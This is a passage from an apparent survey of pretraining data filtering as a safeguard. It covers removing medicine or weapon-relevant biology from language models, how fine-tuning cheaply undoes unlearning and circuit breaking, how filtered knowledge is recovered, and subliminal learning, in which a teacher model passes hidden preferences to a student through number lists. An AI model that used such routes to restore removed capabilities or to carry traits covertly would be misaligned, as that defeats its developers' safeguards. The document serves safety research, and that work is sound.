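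### Finding the medical tokens

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove because the models they trained were too small to show any really dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that was bad at medicine but still good at neighbouring subjects, especially biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

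Nobody can label billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford started from the features of a sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B, and worked in four steps:

1. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical descriptions. This left about 600 features.
2. On a sample of documents, the researchers marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual.
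3. They extended the marks to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels, because running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have cost too much.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing. It still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens.

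### Hiding tokens or dropping documents

Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text, while removal might turn "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch" into "The nurse [hidden] before lunch". For comparison, they trained other models on a corpus without the documents that a second classifier had flagged as medical.

Dropping whole documents is cruder because it removes non-medical text and leaves some medical text behind. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so many that passed the filter still contained some.

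The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford looked at each model's prediction error on medical papers and worked out how much computation an ordinary model needs to reach the same error:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Training the model with token removal therefore took more than 7,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model to predict medical text equally well. Both slowdowns were lower for smaller models.

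A rough conversion makes these numbers easier to picture. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew with roughly the square of a model's size:

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million  1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million

On medical text, the document-filtered model therefore performed about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million weights, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million. Because 22 million is below the smallest size in the main experiment, the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the measured models. Its exact value is less certain than the large gap between the two methods.

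Prediction error also makes the loss of knowledge look larger than it is. A model that has not been trained to write "catheter" will give the word a low probability even where it represents fairly well what a nurse in the text is doing. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models with exams.

### Exam scores and wrong answers

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in the humanities and in science subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

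Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this side effect more finely. They filtered medicine from the same kind of corpus and recorded how much less probable the correct answers to exam questions became. For models with about 1 billion weights, the error on correct answers rose by these amounts:

| Filter | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
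| Tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

With either filter, the model lost about a third as much ability in biology as in medicine. The two subjects share many facts, so no filter could remove one without affecting the other.

When Rathi and Radford asked their models everyday health questions, the token-filtered ones often produced fluent nonsense. One listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, defined a cold as a lack of heat. The word "cold" was still common in training text about the weather, but the filter had hidden it where it meant an illness. Orwell's regime similarly keeps the word *free* but removes its political meaning.

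That answer shows a gap in the model's knowledge of words. The botulism answer could come from a gap in vocabulary, in medical knowledge, or in both. Rathi and Radford had no corpus that kept the medical facts but described them in plain words, so their results cannot separate the two.

### Removing content without removing vocabulary

A study of proteins comes closer to separating the effect of removing information from that of removing vocabulary. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and some models learn from these strings much as language models learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. These proteins use the same letters as all others, so filtering them out removed information but left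 the model's vocabulary unchanged.

In one test, the researchers had the models predict how mutations change a protein and measured how well the predictions correlated with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the ordinary models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both, so the filtered models were not worse in general.

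For both Othello-GPT and the protein models, performance followed the information in the training data rather than the available vocabulary. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from data that contained the necessary information but no words for the board. The protein models did worse on viruses when that information was missing, even though they had every letter they needed. They did not fail completely, since they could apply some of what they had learned from other proteins.

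### A category without its parts

Models trained on text filtered to remove medicine could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. Rathi and Radford trained probes to make this distinction, and the probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones. The gap closed as the models grew. But probes for telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one.

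Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they hadn't. Similarly, someone who knows no Finnish can sort newspapers into Finnish and English, but can't sort the Finnish ones into sport and politics. If Rathi and Radford are right, the pattern that the first probe found may stand for "unfamiliar" rather than "medical". Training a probe on medicine and testing it on another missing subject, such as chess, could show which it is.

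Either way, the models had a concept of the subject but few of its details. A doctor's concept of medicine includes details, such as how a stroke differs from an infection, that the doctor needs to treat patients. A filter could therefore achieve its purpose even if the model still represents the dangerous subject.

The second test used only the smallest models, with 61 million weights, so larger ones might draw some of these distinctions. The document-filtered models did better on this test than the token-filtered ones, presumably because more medical text had got through the filter. A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, as the first linear probes for Othello-GPT's board showed.

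### Deep Ignorance

The best-known experiment on a dangerous subject used larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose developers cannot take back the published weights or control what people do with them.

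Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 technical papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus. In the second stage, a classifier selected which of the remaining documents to discard. Because the word search had cleared most of the corpus, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

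A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main corpus. This filter works from a word list but removes content, except where a document describes the same facts without the listed terms.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but less sensitive biology. Many of these questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Those models' scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

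O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten with false facts. They expected this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better. If so, part of a filtered model's low score comes from unfamiliar vocabulary, and the model can recover that part without learning any true facts.

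### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

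The filtered models must therefore have been able to represent the facts in the abstracts, at least well enough to answer questions about them. They had lacked the information, and one passage in a prompt could supply it. But the test was easy by design. Finding an answer in an abstract takes ordinary reading comprehension, and a model that can do this might still fail at a task that requires deep background knowledge, such as noticing that a published method will not work.

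A filtered model with access to a search engine can look up some of what its developers removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can use the search engine themselves, so the model may add little. They see a possible benefit for developers who keep their weights private, because these developers could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted users and to no outside source for everyone else.

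A second safeguard, circuit breaking, did keep models from using the abstracts. It trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its activations, and these models did badly even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the forbidden subject and also gave it the abstracts.

### Models that never learned and models that unlearned

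Circuit breaking belongs to a family of methods called unlearning, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Another common unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's activations for the forbidden subject towards a random direction. At first, unlearning can look more thorough than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model's prediction error on medical text was three times as high after RMU as after token removal.

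Fine-tuning on medical papers reversed this order. The RMU model's error dropped steeply within a few steps, and at the largest model size it matched an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on one-thirteenth of the text that the token-removal model needed. In Deep Ignorance, even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge.

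Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found a particularly clear difference in chess between models that had unlearned how to respond to check and models that had never been taught to. They continued training both kinds without rewarding them for predicting replies to check. The models that had unlearned the skill by one common method regained most of it within 12 steps, while those never taught it barely changed. Since this training did not teach the skill, the skill must have survived the unlearning.

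### How fast a filtered model catches up

Filtering is more durable than unlearning, but a filtered model can still learn the removed subject from less data than a new model would need. Marosi and Antal tested this by training their filtered chess models on replies to check. The models learned to respond with less than 1% of the data a new model would have needed, or 3–8% if the count includes some warm-up steps that did not cover the skill.

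The researchers taught the same models an artificial rule that gave consistently wrong replies, to test whether any new rule would be this easy to learn. The two rules were equally hard for a new model to learn, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the artificial rule as for the real one. Their earlier training had therefore prepared them specifically for the real rule.

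Even models trained only on games without a check could rank replies to check quite well. Among legal replies, their top-ranked move was the one played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for ordinary models. Models not trained on replies to check mainly lacked the rule that a player must respond to it. One of them, which had received such replies as input but was not trained on them, gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model.

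Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training text of a model with 7 billion weights. The filtered model then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same stage. After they restored Rust to the training text, the filtered model recovered half of the lost accuracy. This took only 2.1% as many tokens as the unfiltered model had used to reach the same level.

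Recovering the lost performance can be very cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viruses for no more than about $80 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the filtered-out biology, and reported that the models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it.

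Some measures, however, overstate how far a filtered model has caught up. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with 1 billion weights matched an unfiltered model's error on medical papers after training on only 100,000 tokens of such papers, about the length of a novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from, so the model had probably picked up the style and common terms of medical papers, which lowers the average error a lot, but still lacked most of the facts. The Rust model gives a better idea of recovery because the researchers also had it write programs. When Rust returned to the training text, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After further training equal to 13% of the original amount, the figures were 37% and 41%.

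Glarou and Jaggi used the discarded documents to make the filtered model catch up more slowly. Every 50 steps, they interrupted normal training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's error, which is 20 times as many as after filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of its training text.

### Labels that miss something

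All these filters depend on labels, and the labels are often wrong. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding anything remotely suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that to find 98% of the hazardous documents, a classifier from Deep Ignorance had to flag more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

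Shilov and colleagues propose to let the model learn the subject, but in a part of the network that developers can delete. This approach is called knowledge localization. They reserve a small share of each layer for the unwanted subject, then treat the text in three ways:

- Text that clearly belongs to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly doesn't belong passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest learns to work without them.
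- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the developers set the weights reserved for the subject to zero. Mislabelled text does less harm than it would with a filter, because the reserved weights soon become good at predicting text about the subject. Training on an unlabelled passage about it then mostly adjusts those weights.

Shilov and colleagues first tested knowledge localization by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, a model trained on filtered text quickly learned the language, but knowledge localization still removed much of it. They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, this model knew less biology than filtered models, though training it took about 6% more computation. It needed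 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a strictly filtered model and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each subject gets its own removable module, so a developer can train one model and switch on virology only for a vaccine laboratory. To compare methods, the researchers calculated how far into its training an ordinary model has the same error on a removed subject as the restricted model. When only half of the text had labels, an ordinary model matched the filtered model 85% of the way through training and the modular model 60% of the way through. Filtering had therefore removed little of the ability, and the modules had removed more but still only part of it.

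### Larger models and commercial developers

Several groups have found that filtering has more effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues saw the gap between filtered and ordinary models widen as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model's progress on virology papers comes mostly from learning English, which a filter doesn't prevent. A larger model already knows English, so more of its further progress depends on learning facts about viruses.

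Larger models may also learn a removed subject more easily afterward. Marosi and Antal found that the better a model had become at everything else, the less data it needed to regain a missing skill. Rathi and Radford found the same trend when they measured the data as a share of a model's original training text. In the protein models, however, that share grew with model size. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering might eventually stop improving, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. The largest of these models has 7 billion weights, so the question remains open for the most capable systems.

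Developers of leading models have published little about their own filters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Filtering reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved its useful abilities. The remaining lead suggests that a practical filter leaves a lot of harmful information in the data, or that a model can answer many such questions from general science.

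Anthropic, which helped develop the removable modules, says it has not used them in any production model and may never do so. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the filter for the language model Beam covered duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and filtering for individual harms is still to come.

### Toxic text

Filtering works less well against toxic language, such as insults and threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Medicine consists largely of facts that a model cannot guess, many of them in technical terms. A cruel remark, by contrast, may use only common words and require only knowledge of what hurts people, which a model can learn from novels and advice columns. If a filter removed examples of cruelty, the model could still compose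 new ones from what it learned elsewhere, and removing that material too would ruin the model.

Rathi and Radford describe research, including a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which reducing the amount of toxic text in the training data made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. This made it harder to teach them to respond properly to toxic requests.

Some dangerous skills resemble toxicity in this respect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, which is closely tied to defending computers. Both require the ability to find security flaws, whether to exploit or repair them.

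### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

The research on toxicity suggests a general objection to filtering. A model may need to know about a subject to recognise a dangerous question and refuse it. If developers filter the subject out, the model might respond unpredictably or confidently give a wrong answer, like the one about botulism.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual, then giving them new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

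The successful model could learn to refuse without understanding medicine, by refusing whenever a question contained terms that were rare in its training text. Rathi and Radford think this is roughly what happened. It also explains the difference from toxicity, since a model trained without toxic text has still trained on the words that make up an insult and gets no such signal from them.

If the model refuses questions because they are unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects missing from its training text. The results don't show whether it would, because all the other requests in the test were everyday ones. The model's trouble with neurology and infectious disease also suggests that it couldn't easily refuse one medical question and answer another. A developer who wants a model to explain the dose of a painkiller but not how to poison someone with it would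 have to leave medicine in the training text and rely on other safeguards.

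## Whether a model can work out what was left out

A filter that deletes every statement of a dangerous fact can leave hints about it in documents that look harmless. If a model can combine those hints, it can still work out the fact. Researchers have looked for this ability in models trained on indirect evidence, where no single document gives the answer, and in models trained only on old text, which contains little or nothing about later discoveries.

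### The unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could learn a fact after someone had deleted every statement of it from the training text. They worried, for example, that descriptions of standard laboratory protocols might together hint at something more dangerous. Their experiments used harmless facts as stand-ins, and the main one hid the identity of a city:

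1. They chose five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337".
2. For each city they wrote about 5,000 short exchanges that gave its distance or compass direction from a known city. In one of them, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.
3. They left out known cities within 2,000 km, because a short distance would give the answer away, and added small errors so that the distances would not match figures the model had memorised.
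4. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022, on the exchanges for all five cities.
5. They asked the model which city "City 50337" was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

A document that puts the unnamed city 16,900 km from Sydney narrows its location only to a circle on the globe. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually picks one of them. Three such documents together nearly identify the city as Paris, although no single one does.

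Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were typical foods of neighbouring countries, although the training exchanges never mentioned food. Researchers call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data, not the prompt.

GPT-3.5 had read about Paris before the experiment, so it had to match a new label to a city it already represented. The experiment therefore resembles word restriction, with "City 50337" in place of "Paris". A model that had never read about Paris might have worked out where the city was, but could not have known its name or its food. The result is good evidence that replacing a name with a code hides little from a model that already has the concept, but weaker evidence that a model could reconstruct a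 subject missing from all its training.

### Evidence spread over many documents

Treutlein and colleagues used four other tasks. In one, the model trained on individual flips of a biased coin and then had to give the probability of heads. A single flip hardly distinguishes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, each flip provides this much evidence on average:

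0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.04 bits

The researchers calculated that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when they had to choose a figure, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. A censor reading the documents one at a time would have had no reason to delete any of them.

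In another task, several variables each had a value of 0 or 1, and the training text stated only whether sums of them were odd or even. Suppose A + B is even, B + C is odd and A + B + C is odd. Since A + B is even, C must be 1 to make the total odd. B must then be 0 to make B + C odd, and A must be 0 to make A + B even. After training on sums like these, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

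The researchers also made up names for 19 arithmetic functions and trained the model on single results such as f(19) = 6. The model could often write out the rule, here "divide by three and round down", and work backwards from a result to the number that produced it. It did worse on rules that multiply and then add. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

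In these tasks the hidden fact had a meaningless label, which might still help a model store what it learns. In the last task, which had no label, the model trained on numbers produced by two unnamed rules, such as "subtract one" and "triple", and then had to pick the pair from five possible rules. It did badly, but better than the baseline. A model can therefore form and report an idea that its fine-tuning data never named, though a name may make this easier.

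GPT-3.5 seems to have worked out the answers during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, it essentially failed on the cities, coins and odd-or-even tasks. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. The researchers still thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge, because doing so would take more complex inferences from messier text. Current models are far more capable than either, so that judgement is weak evidence about them. However, after O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology, their models did no better than chance on the hardest version of the test, so any hints that remained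 were not enough for them to work out the answers.

Later studies have found other inferences of this kind. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. The model then replied in German when a prompt cast it as Pangolin. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to always take the riskier of two options. Some of these models then described themselves as risky, although the researchers had not taught them to.

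*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is about the reverse inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it sees later. For example, a model that had read about the Pangolin chatbot might infer that some German replies came from it. The paper also cites evidence that models learn more from sources whose claims fit their later training than from sources whose claims conflict with it, even when no document labels the sources as reliable.

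### Traits passed on through numbers

A corpus can also carry information that no reader would recognise. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
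2. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often becomes much more likely to name cats. In one version with wolves, the share of answers mentioning them rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

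The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect, so the frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models, they produced only 5–36%.

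A person could not infer the teacher's preference for cats from the numbers, because the link between the two depends on the teacher's weights. Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers then moves its weights in roughly the direction that the teacher's had moved, so the student acquires the preference too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that models with different starting weights would link preferences to numbers in different ways, so the student could not recover the teacher's preference from the numbers.

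*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that the original result depended on a shared base model. Tang and colleagues found that this condition is not strict. They trained many pairs of Pythia models, along with control students whose teachers had no special preference, and counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
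|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some preference passed between models with nothing in common except their design and the contents of their training data, but the effect was tiny.

Nief and colleagues consider the whole phenomenon a fragile by-product of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a table of weights W₀ and trains a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

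W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r sets how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. The preference for wolves was strongest at a rank of 32 and faded at much higher ranks. The researchers found no effect when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. The preference for wolves also depended on the prompt. Students that had trained with a standard opening instruction named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instruction and 12.9% without it.

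In all these experiments, the student already had the concept of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that studies of this kind cannot show whether a student of an owl-loving teacher acquires the love of owls or only the concept of owls. The experiments therefore do not show that a model can acquire a concept it lacks the means to represent.

When a language model rewrites a corpus, as in most of the experiments with simplified English, it acts as a teacher, and checking the vocabulary would not reveal any traits it passes on to the new model. If the new model starts from its own random weights, traits should pass only weakly through training data made of numbers. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered prose, which can carry much more meaning than numbers.

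### Models trained on old text

Historical language models are trained only on text from before a chosen date. This removes later discoveries along with the words for them, so researchers cannot use these models to separate the effect of missing words from the effect of missing knowledge. Researchers can still check what a model can work out beyond its training text, because the later discoveries are already known.

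The largest is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The cutoff date comes from US copyright law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages. It has the same design and used the same amount of computation, according to their release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

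The twin did better on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors computers made when transcribing the text from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

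Nobody had written a computer program in a modern language by 1930, so the researchers tested whether historical models could learn Python from a few examples in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than modern ones, and every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the function and its reverse are:

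encoded letter = (letter + 5) mod 26
decoded letter = (letter − 5) mod 26

The model wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing the plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because swapping the sign is one of the most obvious small edits and the model had many attempts. The historical models did improve at Python, slowly but steadily, with more training. The prompt supplied all the notation, so the test measures how far information in a prompt can make up for a subject missing from training.

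Michael Hla set a harder task for his historical model, GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, he later trained the model on more physics texts and fine-tuned it on physics. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, on observations that the physics of 1900 could not explain.

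One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint ultraviolet light can do this where bright red light cannot, which makes no sense if light is only a wave. Einstein's explanation in 1905 was that light arrives in packets, each with an energy that depends on the light's frequency f and a constant h:

E = h · f

The version Hla describes scored 0.58 on his physics test, and he recommends a later version that did better. He warns that he expects the model to do well only on physics prompts.

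Even a perfect score would not amount to rediscovering quantum physics, because Hla told the model which observations mattered, while physicists in 1900 had to find that out for themselves. The rewards also added information, since the grader has to know what a good answer looks like. Each mark of right or wrong provides at most one bit, but reinforcement learning uses a great many marks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a small model can follow hints than about whether it can make a discovery.

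### Later facts in old corpora

The value of a historical model depends on keeping later text out, which has proved difficult. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. It could also give a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because some modern documents carry the wrong date and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. When the researchers used newer AI systems to transcribe scanned pages, the systems sometimes inserted modern facts.

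Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one modern model to judge talkie's answers and another to talk with it, and an earlier version of talkie began writing in lists like those on websites.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern influences out of TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, they used only answers whose words all came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the". They argued that answers written by a modern model would bring in modern vocabulary and attitudes even if they contained no modern facts.

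They then asked several historical models about events before and after each model's cutoff. The strict score requires the right year and correct details, and the relaxed score requires only the details.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
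| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These rates make the corpora look cleaner than they are, because the models also failed to recall most of the events they could have read about. If a model recalls leaked events as well as earlier ones, a rough estimate of how many leaked is:

share of later events in the corpus ≈ recall after cutoff / recall before cutoff

Using the relaxed scores, this gives about 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for talkie. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one and is harder to recall. It could also be lower if some answers were lucky guesses.

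Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library catalogue dated each series by its first year, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a worse failure. Liu wanted a Classical Chinese corpus that ended in 1840, but the files had no publication dates, so the first version dated each book by the first dynasty its opening lines seemed to mention. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had little text from after 1644 except for stray modern material. A model trained on this corpus was given a list of emperors' reign names that stopped at the one current in 1840, and it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

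Liu dated the books again and removed late passages, but a search for other signs of late material still found some, including at least four books that seem to date from after 1840 and 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic. Liu also measured how well the new model predicted histories of China, compared with a modern model. By this measure, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising to the new model as events up to 1820, which fits the intended cutoff. But none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late material that the search had found. Similarly, if a developer filters out a dangerous subject, the model could pass every test even though the corpus still contains that subject.

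Part of a historical model's poor performance on modern tests comes from unfamiliar language rather than missing knowledge. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions about everyday activities from a modern common-sense test in older English, with details to match. For example, baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewriting also changed some of the content, so the size of the language effect is uncertain.

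### Doubt that does not appear in the text

A model's own statements are a poor guide to what its training left out. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a model with 318 million weights on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no English letters or Arabic numerals. They then measured its perplexity on 92 descriptions each of real events, invented events, and real events with an invented detail.

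| Type of event | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented | The emperor orders Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real with an invented detail | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high on descriptions of invented events as on descriptions of real ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned facts as well as grammar, since none of the full descriptions of real events appeared more than once in its training text. But familiar phrases may explain part of the difference. The phrase about Huo Qubing and Longxi appeared 40 times in that text, while the phrase about conquering the Arab Empire did not appear at all.

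The model's writing did not reflect this difference. It used phrases of doubt in 3.5% of its answers to questions outside its training text and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. In Classical Chinese, an official often begins a confident answer with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know", and the model apparently learned such formulas as a matter of style. The comparison comes from successive copies of one model, so Chen and colleagues call it only suggestive. But none of the eight models they tested, in three languages, expressed doubt in a way that matched its perplexity.

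None of these models was trained in how to answer users. Developers can teach a model to say when it is unsure. Without such training, the probabilities a model assigns to words would be a better sign of what it has learned than its answers.

### The leap to a new idea

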